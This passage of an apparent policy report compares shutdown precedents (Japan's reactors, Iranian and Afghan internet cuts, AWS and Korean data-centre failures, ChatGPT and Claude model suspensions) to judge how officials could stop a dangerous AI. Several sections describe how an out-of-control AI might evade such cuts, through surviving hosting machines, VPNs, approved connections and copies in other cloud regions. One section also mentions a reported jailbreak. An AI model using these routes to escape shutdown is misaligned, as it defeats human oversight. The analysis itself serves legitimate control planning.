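Neidell and colleagues estimated that the halt caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have about 28% of its population. If the death rate was the same in the rest of the country, the total would be about 4,600. Their research brief puts deaths from the accident at 1,362, made up of 1,232 from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation. The claim that the halt killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the result from the cities to the whole country.

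That extension is open to doubt, because many rural homes burn kerosene for heat and would be less affected by a rise in electricity prices. The price rises also had other causes, including a weaker yen, which made imported fuel more expensive. Officials were urging people to save electricity at the same time, so some may have heated their homes less because of that. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and counting them would make the halt look worse. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding that higher electricity prices raised deaths in very cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

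A more basic objection is that the halt was meant to prevent another accident, since it could not undo the one that had already happened. It still looks unjustified if the next accident would have been similar, because it would have had to prevent more than three of them in four years to avert as many deaths as it caused. But officials feared something much worse. If an accident could have killed 92,000 people, a 5% chance of preventing it would have justified 4,600 deaths. Most experts would consider both that death toll and that probability far too high, so the estimate is still evidence against keeping the whole fleet off for years, though much weaker evidence against a few months' halt for inspections.

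### Deaths caused by substitutes

The deaths in Japan came from having less electricity, at a higher price, after the reactors shut down. Similarly, after 11 September, Americans switched from flying to driving, which is more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated 353 additional road deaths in the following three months, more than the number of passengers who died on the four planes, and later 1,595 over twelve months, according to *Terrorism, Dread Risk and Bicycle Accidents*. In *9/11, Act II*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer found that the increase varied by region and that additional driving explained it best.

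The airspace closure caused few of these deaths. It lasted two days, and if the 353 deaths were spread evenly over the three months, only about eight happened during it. The others resulted from a fear of flying that outlasted the closure. In a power cut, people turn to more dangerous substitutes immediately, such as the candles and indoor generators that killed people in Spain in 2025.

### What made the halts possible

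Each of these systems had a safe stopped state, in which it could stay off without causing further damage. An aircraft reaches that state by landing, but a reactor takes longer because its fuel still produces heat, equal to about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. Electric pumps have to remove that heat. Officials who blacked out a region to stop an AI system would also cut the outside supply to any nuclear station there, which would then depend on its diesel generators for cooling.

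The halts also depended on substitutes, someone with the authority to order a halt, and a danger everyone could see. The last two columns below apply the same tests to cuts aimed at an AI system.

| Condition | Airspace | Japan's reactors | Electricity | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stopped state | Yes, on the ground | Yes, with cooling | Not for patients, water or winter heating | Yes for the computers, often not for the services that run on them |
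| Substitutes | Roads, railways, later flights | Gas, oil and coal | Batteries and generators, often only for hours | Paper or another provider, if customers have prepared |
| Central authority | Air traffic controllers and national regulators | Shared by the government, companies and governors | Grid operators, with doubtful legal power to act against an AI system | Each company controls only its own sites |
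| Visible trigger | Crashes; an ash cloud | Meltdowns on television | Probably none | Probably none |

The most serious problem with halting electricity as a precaution is that it has no safe stopped state. A stranded air passenger can wait two days in a hotel, but a patient on an oxygen machine may have only a few hours when the power goes out. Better backup power would reduce this danger, though no country could put a generator in every home.

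A cloud company can switch off its machines and leave them off without damaging them, but a hospital that keeps its records on them may have no alternative. If an AI system had copies at several companies, each would have to act, and no one can reach them all with a single order, as Sliney could with air traffic. Some governments do have that kind of control over their country's internet connections.

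A visible danger would be the hardest of these conditions to arrange in advance. Sliney could order every plane to land without asking headquarters partly because anyone watching television could see the danger. The evidence against an AI system might be log files that only a few engineers understood and the developer disputed. An official who blacked out a region on that evidence and turned out to be wrong could not expect to be forgiven so easily.

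## Governments that cut their own internet: Iran and Afghanistan

On 8 January 2026, the Iranian government disconnected an estimated 92 million people from the internet in one evening (Prakash, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). Three months earlier, the Taliban had cut off internet and telephone service across Afghanistan. Neither government cut the electricity, so the two cases give some idea of what a country loses when only its communications networks go down.

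### How a government disconnects a country

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces which addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. Operators need a government's licence to do business, so the government can order them to disconnect and rarely needs to touch the cables.

A government can cut its own internet most easily where a few companies carry all the foreign traffic. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) explains that Iran has two international gateways. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most of the traffic, and a research institute mainly serves universities.

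An operator can withdraw its route announcements, which leaves the rest of the world with no route to its customers. The Afghan operators did this. The number of address blocks announced from Afghanistan fell from 604 to 197 in 20 minutes, according to *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025). An operator can instead keep announcing its routes and discard the traffic when it arrives.

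Iran used both methods in 2019 and has since relied mainly on discarding traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iranian address blocks visible from abroad fell from 85% to 55% in 2019, but stayed between 80% and 88% during the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns. Discarding traffic at the gateway allows one company, working from one place, to disconnect the country while still letting chosen traffic through.

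A government can also limit the damage by cutting only mobile data, since protesters organise on their phones while banks and offices mostly use fixed lines. Iran did this at night during the 2022 protests. The table combines the two studies of Iran with *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech.

| Iranian shutdown | Length | What stayed online |
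|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 5 to 6 days | The domestic network, for most people |
| From September 2022 | About 100 hours, over two weeks of nights | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | 4 days to 2 weeks | Domestic services and some approved foreign access |
| January 2026 | 17 to 20 days | Almost nothing at first, then the domestic network |
| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | 86 to 88 days | The domestic network and approved users |

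The lengths differ because access came back in stages, so researchers disagree about when a shutdown ended.

### Afghanistan: two days without internet or phones

Senior Taliban officials opposed the shutdown before it began. Afghanistan International, a London-based news channel, reports that a delegation including the head of the central bank travelled to Kandahar to warn the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, of the risks. He went ahead, and on 15 September 2025 the authorities switched off fibre-optic internet in Balkh province to "prevent vice". The ban soon reached as many as 15 provinces. Banks in Balkh's capital had such trouble that the Taliban governor exempted them within days.

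At about 5 p.m. on 29 September, all of Afghanistan went offline. Fixed lines failed first and mobile service followed within about half an hour, the reverse of the usual order. The phone masts had lost the fibre that carried their calls, rather than running out of power as they did in Iberia.

People in Afghanistan could not phone, text or go online for 48 hours, according to *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the UN mission there (UNAMA) that describes interviews with 111 people. Nearly all banks closed and the cash machines stopped, so some patients could not pay for treatment. CBS News reports that air traffic control systems went offline and that Kabul airport cancelled all its flights the next day. Customs officers could not process imports, which left hundreds of lorries waiting at one crossing from Iran. Police sent messages by radio and motorcycle.

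Aid agencies were already dealing with an earthquake and large numbers of people returning from Pakistan. When rain flooded the tents of earthquake survivors, relief workers could not reach their headquarters for help, and the families had nowhere to sleep for two days. At the border, agencies ran out of cash for returnees and could not send money electronically, so the camps became overcrowded.

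Hospitals could still treat people but could not call for ambulances, blood or extra staff. In Laghman province, a baby died after its mother, who was bleeding heavily, waited hours for a transfer because the hospital's ambulance had broken down and nobody could phone for another. A health worker in Zabul said three children died because the hospital could not ask their relatives to fetch blood. A doctor in Badghis said five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call in doctors. An aid organisation attributed at least two more deaths to delays at the border.

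That makes 11 deaths, though some of these patients might have died anyway. The shutdown's true death toll could also be much higher, because UNAMA spoke to staff at only a few of the country's hospitals.

The authorities gave no reason for the national cut. Rumours spread that American troops had landed at Bagram air base or that there had been a coup, and some people rushed to buy food. Officials who cut a network to stop an AI system would also lose their quickest means of explaining why. They would need broadcasters that do not depend on the internet. Some of these stayed on air in Afghanistan.

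Service returned on 1 October, although rumours had put the shutdown at up to 30 days, according to Madory (2025) in *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”*. A Taliban official said that the prime minister had ordered the restoration, according to Afghanistan International's *Internet Restored On Prime Minister’s Orders, Says Taliban Official* (2025). Insiders told the BBC, in an investigation carried by Dawn, that ministers in Kabul were thought to have acted against Akhundzada's order. The New York Times heard a similar account but could not verify it, according to its article in Deccan Herald. If the BBC's sources are right, the damage persuaded senior officials within two days to defy a leader whom their ideology requires them to obey.

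### Iran: from four days to three months

During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran blocked most foreign traffic at the gateway, saying it wanted to deter Israeli cyberattacks. Traffic to the rest of the world fell by about 90%, according to Filterwatch (2025), a group that monitors Iranian censorship, but domestic services kept running.

The cut of 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, was cruder. Traffic began to fall at about 8 p.m. and had almost stopped by 10:15. The authorities also took down the domestic network and the special SIM cards of approved users, which had kept working in June, so some observers thought they had acted in a rush. Domestic services began to return around 18 January and foreign connections just over a week later, but traffic was still only a quarter of its earlier level because the government now blocked everything it had not approved.

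Iran cut its foreign links again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours, or 87 days, before access began to return (Dovhaniuk, *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, 2026). Mobile data in Tehran at times cost $7.50 a gigabyte, about 100 times the normal price (Los Angeles Times, *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown*, 2026). The day after the shutdown ended, connectivity was at 86% of its normal level, but traffic was at only 40%.

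### Exemptions that lower the cost and weaken the cut

Iran could keep its foreign links closed for three months partly because it had spent years building the National Information Network, a domestic internet that works without them. In November 2026 the head of the country's cyberspace centre said that banking, ride-hailing and messaging inside Iran keep working when the outside connection is off (Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026)). The government also gives selected users access to the global internet. In April it launched "Internet Pro" for authorised businesses and state bodies (IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026)), and approved accounts kept posting on X throughout the shutdown (ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026)).

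These exemptions would seriously weaken a cut aimed at an AI system. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 11,000 Iranian machines, roughly 1% of the usual number, were still visible from abroad at the low point of the second shutdown. The largest group belonged to a mobile operator's core network, and the next largest, 1,228 machines, belonged to a web-hosting company. An AI system running on rented servers could be on machines like the hosting company's.

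Some of the machines that stayed visible had never been behind the gateway. About 98% of the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, ran through sites abroad, so TIC could not block them. Other machines only appeared to exist, because a device at the gateway answered scans sent to addresses with no machine behind them. These replies raised the number of Iranian machines that seemed to answer scans to 3.6 times its normal level after each shutdown. Anyone abroad who relied on such scans, or on route announcements, would have misjudged whether Iran was connected.

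People found ways around the cuts too. Aceto and colleagues report that millions of Iranians kept some foreign access in June 2025 by using virtual private networks and similar tools, and that some used Starlink satellite terminals in January 2026. Afghan traders went to the border and bought Iranian SIM cards. An AI agent that had already broken into other organisations could probably find some of these routes, and might use an approved company's connection.

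Cutting a country's foreign links does not stop the computers inside it. A model in an Iranian data centre could have kept running and reached any machine on the domestic network. The cut would have made it harder for the model to attack targets abroad or copy itself there. That could help a lot early in an emergency, but officials would still have had to find the data centre to shut the model down. Closing the domestic network as well would isolate the model better, but it would also disconnect banks and hospitals, causing the kind of harm Afghanistan suffered.

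### How to estimate the cost

Most published figures for the cost of a shutdown come from a simple formula:

cost = (annual output ÷ 365) × (share of output that depends on the internet) × (days offline)

Iran's annual output is roughly $400 billion, or $1.1 billion a day. If 5% of it depended on the internet, each day offline would cost $55 million. For each of three published figures for the daily cost, the table calculates the share of output that would have to depend on the internet.

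| Source of the daily figure | Cost per day | Implied share of output | Cost of 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBlocks | $37 million | 3.4% | $3.2 billion |
| FactNameh, a fact-checking site | About $40 million | 3.6% | $3.5 billion |
| Dovhaniuk, who gives no source | More than $6 million | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |

The NetBlocks figure comes from the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*, and IODA quotes FactNameh's.

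Such estimates differ mainly because analysts use different shares. The share could cover only telecom and software companies, or every shop that takes orders on Instagram. Analysts also choose different exchange rates, which matters when a currency is collapsing, and may or may not count days of partial access. Like the output-based value of lost electricity, the formula ignores sales that firms make up later. It also assumes every day costs the same. That may be roughly right for a few days, but over three months some firms adapt and others go bankrupt.

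For Iran, the figures near $40 million a day are more believable than $6 million. About 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy, according to FactNameh. A loss of $40 million a day is $4 for each of them, about a third of the country's average daily output per person. At $6 million, each would have lost only 60 cents a day, which does not fit reports of incomes falling to zero. But the two higher figures may share a method, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The shutdown's cost is also hard to separate from the war's.

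The formula works badly for Afghanistan, which produces about $17 billion a year, or $47 million a day. With Iran's implied share of 3.4%, the formula puts the cost of the two-day shutdown at only $3 million, although the shutdown closed the banks, the airport and border crossings. Madory quotes a claim that Afghans conduct more than 80% of business transactions online, and using 80% as the share gives $75 million. The $3 million estimate is surely too low, because a bank that cannot open without a connection loses all its business, not just the online part. The $75 million estimate is probably too high, since farmers and most shops could still work. For a cut with no exemptions, a better method is to estimate the loss from each stopped service separately. None of these estimates includes deaths.

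### Whether other governments would do it

Iran's rulers cut communications when protests or war threatened their hold on power. They expected to benefit directly, and most of the harm fell on the public. Officials facing a dangerous AI system would have less incentive to cut power or connectivity, because voters would blame them for the disruption and, even if the cut worked, nobody could be sure it had prevented anything.

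Courts and voters also did little to restrain either government. The one Iranian court known to have intervened in the long shutdown suspended the decision to restore access, according to Finance.ua's *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки* (2026). Democracies have cut connections too, but usually in one region. India cut off Kashmir's internet for months from August 2019, and its Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government could not suspend access indefinitely. Since 2016, the UN Human Rights Council has condemned deliberate disruption that violates human rights law (Internet Society, 2026). That wording does not rule out a short, lawful cut in an emergency, but a government would have to show that its cut qualified.

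Even these governments tried to limit the cost. Iran kept fixed lines on in 2022 and built a domestic network before its longest shutdown, while the Taliban, who had no such network, ended their shutdown after two days. A richer country would lose more each day because more of its economy runs online. The cut would also be harder to carry out in a country like the United States, which has many private operators with their own links abroad and no equivalent of TIC.

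## Cloud failures of 2025 and 2026: what AI shares with essential services

Banks, tax offices and hospitals increasingly rely on data centres owned by a few cloud companies, which also rent computing to AI developers.

A cloud region is a group of nearby data centres from which a provider rents computing to many customers at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, has 39 of them. Each contains at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but no more than 100 kilometres apart (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). A customer that keeps copies of its systems in several zones should survive a fire or power failure in one.

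### Northern Virginia, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's own software deleted the network address of DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia. The database was intact, but programs could no longer find it. Many other Amazon services use DynamoDB to keep track of their work, so they also began to fail. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until 2:20 p.m. the next day, about 14 and a half hours.

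The fault was in a system that AWS had designed to keep working when parts of it failed. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. That night one copy ran very slowly and replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that plan and every address in it. The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

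AWS engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the region needed almost 12 more hours to recover. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts timed out and went back into a queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Once engineers had cleared the queue, new machines started without working network connections, and automatic health checks then took working equipment out of service.

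Machines that customers had already started kept running throughout. During a failure in Tokyo on 11 November 2026, customers also had trouble starting new machines for several hours, while existing ones were unaffected, according to AWS (2026). An AI model already running on rented machines could therefore have kept running through either failure. If officials disabled only the software that manages a cloud, they would disrupt other customers and might leave the AI system running.

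The October failure affected most services in what InfoQ (2025) calls Amazon's most popular region. Customers of Lloyds Bank, users of the payment app Venmo and visitors to the British tax authority's website all had problems. Amazon's call-centre service also failed for much of the outage, and callers heard busy tones or silence. A hospital or public office that used this service could have lost its telephone lines even if its own computers were working.

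Estimates of the cost vary widely. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, expected insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, put the direct losses of American companies at $500 million to $650 million. The head of the monitoring company Catchpoint spoke of hundreds of billions, which is not believable because the American economy produces about $82 billion a day and most of it kept working. The lower estimates leave out the time the public lost, so the true cost was probably higher than $650 million, but far below $100 billion.

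### South Korea, September 2025

Three weeks earlier, on 26 September, a fire broke out in a server room in Daejeon, at the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for South Korea's ministries and local governments. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. About 85% of the systems that stopped were therefore shut down as a precaution.

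Turning the systems back on took weeks. In the first few days, staff restored only 20 of the 36 services that the government considered most important, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Officials later raised the number of affected systems to 709, of which 238 were working on 11 October (The Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%*). So 15 days after the fire, more than half of the 551 systems that staff had shut down as a precaution must still have been off. By 23 October, about 450 of the 709 were back, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

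BEST Magazine reports that only one of the 96 destroyed systems had no backup data, but The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none had servers elsewhere ready to take over. A backup preserves the records, but to restore the system, somebody still has to find machines, install the software and load the data.

The G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work, had no backup. The Asia Business Daily reports that about 191,000 people lost the files they had stored there. Officials said the drive was too large and slow to back up elsewhere. But commercial storage costs roughly $20 per terabyte a month, so a second copy might have cost about $17,000 a month, though security rules could have raised the price.

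A planned power cut would not burn servers, so it should do less permanent damage. But the undamaged systems in Daejeon suggest that services may not return as soon as the electricity does.

### The Gulf, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, what Amazon at first called "objects" struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. According to Amazon's log, the fire department shut off the building's power and its generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn them back on. This was very close to using a physical off-switch. The large data centres in Spain and Portugal had run on their generators through the 2025 blackout, but this one stopped because firefighters were on site, could disable both supplies and had an obvious reason to do so.

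Amazon later confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The log makes it possible to see how the effects grew as more zones failed:

| UAE zones without power | Effect on customers |
|---|---|
| One of three | Customers with copies in other zones carried on; the main storage service worked normally; new machines became slower to get |
| Two of three, about 17 hours later | Storage often failed; nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region; Amazon's control panel stopped working properly |

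Amazon's design allowed for the loss of one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that the standard recovery plan, which relies on the remaining zones, failed when two were lost. The Reuters reporters Kalia and Soni wrote that the authorities cut power to two clusters of data centres, although Amazon's log records firefighters doing so only at the first.

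The banks lost only some of their services. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and telephone centre stopped working, but its website, branches and cash machines did not, according to The National's *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (2026). The bank blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" without naming Amazon, but Kalia and Soni's source said the failure had affected financial institutions that use AWS.

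Customers who stored data only in the Gulf did much worse. A second zone in Bahrain failed about a month after the first, and the whole region went offline. In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in the first UAE zone, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved by then. MongoDB, which runs databases on Amazon's computers, wrote in its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that customers with copies in several regions might see little or no impact. By 1 April, customers with data only in Bahrain could no longer move it.

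The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* carries a Reuters report that the UAE is reconsidering the design of a large AI project after the attacks. It may spread the buildings out and put some underground. That would protect the project against drones, but officials who wanted to stop an AI system there would have more places to switch off.

### Which AI sites are dedicated and which are shared

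Amazon's log for the UAE also lists Bedrock, the service through which customers use AI models from Anthropic and other developers. Bedrock failed in the same region as the storage and databases that other customers relied on. In a cloud region like this, cutting power or connectivity to stop the AI models would probably disrupt those customers too.

The largest AI campuses are different because their owners built or converted them mainly for one or two developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the owners and users of several. The table also shows how the developers share computing with others, according to the companies and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

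| Developer | Large sites | Shared computing | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle (owned by Amazon); Colossus 1 (owned by SpaceXAI) | Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models | Which buildings answer users' requests |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta (owned by Microsoft, which also uses it); Stargate Abilene | Microsoft sells access to its models | Which buildings answer users' requests |
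| Google DeepMind | Papillion | Google's cloud and its own products | How Google divides its chips among these uses |
| Meta | Prometheus | Meta's own apps | How Meta divides its chips |
| SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business | Colossus sites | SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google | Which machines its tenants use |

Even these campuses are not always dedicated to one developer or one purpose. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although a competitor owns it. Amazon says Anthropic uses the type of chip installed at New Carlisle both to train models and to answer requests. Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and changed to frontier AI only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Some of its older buildings may still serve Meta's apps, so anyone planning to cut off the whole campus would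 have to check first.

A dedicated campus may also be easier to stop. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid supply at Fairwater Atlanta was reliable enough for the AI chips to run without on-site generators or batteries. If they still run without them, the chips would stop as soon as the grid supply did.

But a developer's computing does not fit on one campus. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, the largest known site at the end of 2025, had computing power equivalent to about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, so a site as large as New Carlisle would have held only 28% of OpenAI's computing. The remaining 72% would be more than enough to keep a trained model running.

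Epoch AI also concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers. An order to shut down every AI data centre would therefore mainly affect other companies. Officials also could not rely on public data to find all the sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. It concentrates on the largest projects, so it is likely to miss small rented sites where a copy of the AI system could run.

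### How a cut spreads beyond the building

Several data centres may share one substation, and a utility that disconnects the substation cuts off all of them. Disconnecting only one building requires a separate switch and somebody who knows which building it controls.

A sudden cut can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies almost simultaneously, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand. The voltage rose, and grid operators had to intervene to bring it back down, which they did, according to NERC. In 2025, Spain's grid collapsed because the voltage rose faster than its operators could respond. A utility that planned to cut off a gigawatt campus would do better to reduce the campus's demand in steps, if the emergency allowed it.

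Networks and login services can spread the effects much further, because distant machines may depend on a building for these services alone. AWS (2021) describes an internal network in Northern Virginia that carries monitoring, network addresses and checks on who may use a service. When that network became congested in December 2021, Amazon's engineers lost some of the monitoring data they needed to find the problem.

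In October 2025, some customers could not log in to Amazon's control panel in other regions because the login system relied on the Northern Virginia region. Customers of one data-analysis service could not use certain credentials in any region for about an hour and a half. Customers also could not open support cases for nearly three hours. Amazon had moved its support site to another region, but the site locked out legitimate users because an account-checking system sent it invalid data.

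This helps explain why a software fault in Virginia disrupted services around the world, while drone strikes in the Gulf had mostly local effects. The location probably mattered more than whether the cause was a software failure or physical damage, which is how Chan explains the difference. If officials cut the power to all of Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia, the login systems there would stop too, and customers on other continents could have the same trouble as in October 2025.

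### Moving to another region

A customer that loses a region can move to another only if it has kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere, along with its software, settings and encryption keys. It then has to start enough machines in the new region and redirect its users to them. It also needs permission to keep the data there, which a bank or hospital may struggle to get if its regulator requires records to stay in the country. During the October failure, customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though changes took longer than usual to copy to and from Virginia.

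The other region must also have spare capacity. If *n* equal sites share the work and *k* of them fail, each remaining site has to do *n* ÷ (*n* − *k*) times its normal work. With three zones, if one fails, each of the others must do 1.5 times its normal work, so it must normally be less than 67% full. If two fail, the last must do three times its normal work, so it must normally be less than 33% full. A provider that prepared for two failures would have to leave two-thirds of its machines idle normally, and its customers would pay for them.

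Spare capacity is hardest to find for AI. Patrick Kulp of IT Brew asked specialists what would happen to customers if a company that rents out AI chips failed. Greg Clark of the technology firm GDT said it is "not a safe assumption" that customers could find replacement capacity, because demand exceeds supply. Businesses can run their most important work with two providers, but he warned that this is very expensive. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought that a customer who only trains models could move with some delay, but that moving a live database and the AI that depends on it would be much harder.

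Most hospital and bank systems run on ordinary servers. If officials cut off only a building full of AI chips, those servers could stay on, provided they had separate power and network connections. If they did stop, cloud customers would compete with one another for replacement servers, but not with AI developers for chips.

### What regulators require

European regulators have begun to supervise the cloud companies that the financial system depends on. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they published a first list of 19 critical technology providers in November 2025. It includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the data-centre operator Equinix, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators can inspect the listed companies, recommend changes and fine those that do not cooperate. Britain has had rules for "critical third parties" to its financial system since January 2025, but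 a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies.

The European law also requires each bank and insurer to keep a register of its technology contracts, including where its providers hold its data. These registers would give officials part of the list of tenants and their customers that they would need before cutting off a data centre. But the registers cover only finance, and they record the data's location by country, not by building. No comparable public register lists the hospitals or water companies that depend on a given site.

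Governments also treat data centres as essential. Britain made them part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside power and water, and EU law puts cybersecurity duties on their operators. These measures are meant to keep data centres running. Operators that follow them will have more generators, network routes and copies in other places, which make a physical off-switch less effective. If resilience means that a hospital can move its computing to another data centre, officials can cut off the building with less harm, so resilience and shutdown conflict less than if resilience only makes the building harder to stop.

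### Which cuts would be narrow

Cutting off a campus that only trains one developer's models and has its own substation would probably affect few others. The main losses would be the developer's time and the owner's rent. Cutting off an availability zone would do more harm, mostly to customers who kept everything in that zone. Customers who had spread their systems across zones should be able to keep working, as they did on the first day of the UAE outage.

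Cutting off two zones or a whole region would stop banks, public services and AI models together, and many customers would find no spare capacity elsewhere. In Northern Virginia, it would also disrupt other regions that rely on shared login systems. South Korea's government data centre had almost no outside tenants, but a cut there would still have wide effects because so many public services ran in one building.

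Officials may not be able to choose the narrow cut, because it would stop a dangerous model only if no copy had left the campus. Once a developer releases a model to customers, the model probably runs in shared cloud regions on several continents. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told IT Pro that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. The best time for a physical cut is therefore during training or internal testing, when the fewest outsiders depend on the model, but that is also when outsiders are least likely to know that something has gone wrong.

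## When AI services themselves were switched off

A government or developer can withdraw an AI service and leave the power, the network and every other program in the data centre running, so the harm depends on what people were using the AI for. Italy's privacy regulator withdrew a service this way in 2023, and the American government did so in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also halted parts of their own work several times since July 2026.

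### Italy without ChatGPT, April 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, which was then four months old. The authority saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. The ban began the next day and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Only Italy lost the service, so economists could compare its programmers with those in neighbouring countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to follow 1,786 people in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. The main measure was whether a person published a release, a version of a program that others can install, on a given day. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points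 on the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the ban. They thought programmers lost time mainly by searching for workarounds, so even the fall in releases is weak evidence of how people would manage without ChatGPT.

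Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) did not reproduce the 50% figure when they replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant effect on output overall. People did close fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), with the daily rate falling by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%. But users with newer accounts, whom the researchers treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

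ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023. In one test that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect. Beginners may have lost more time to its mistakes than they saved by using it, which could explain this result.

Another analysis of the same ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The studies disagree about whether output fell, so the ban is weak evidence of a large loss. It is also weak evidence of a small one, because programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and some reached ChatGPT despite the ban. OpenAI's computers kept running, so a ban on users in one country would not stop a system that was acting on its own.

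### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. That Friday, the US Department of Commerce put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026).

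The order covered only some users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality.

Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says its tests showed that several weaker models could do the same. David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed the company had refused to fix the flaw, according to Agentpedia (2026), a website that summarises press reports. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

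The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often.

This is the closest precedent for officials ordering a leading AI model offline as a precaution. They acted within three days of the model's launch, on evidence that the developer disputed, and used export law instead of waiting for one of the shutdown bills to pass. But they feared that people would misuse the model. Anthropic still had the weights, and the order did not require it to stop running the model for its American staff. An order like this would do little of what is needed to stop a model that was itself out of control.

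The suspension also came when customers had unusually little to lose. They had had Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have built anything that worked only with it. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and most customers could go back to the one they had used the week before. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect a return to normal, because of the stricter filter and new limits on use. There seems to be no public estimate of what customers lost.

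### What withdrawing a model would cost now

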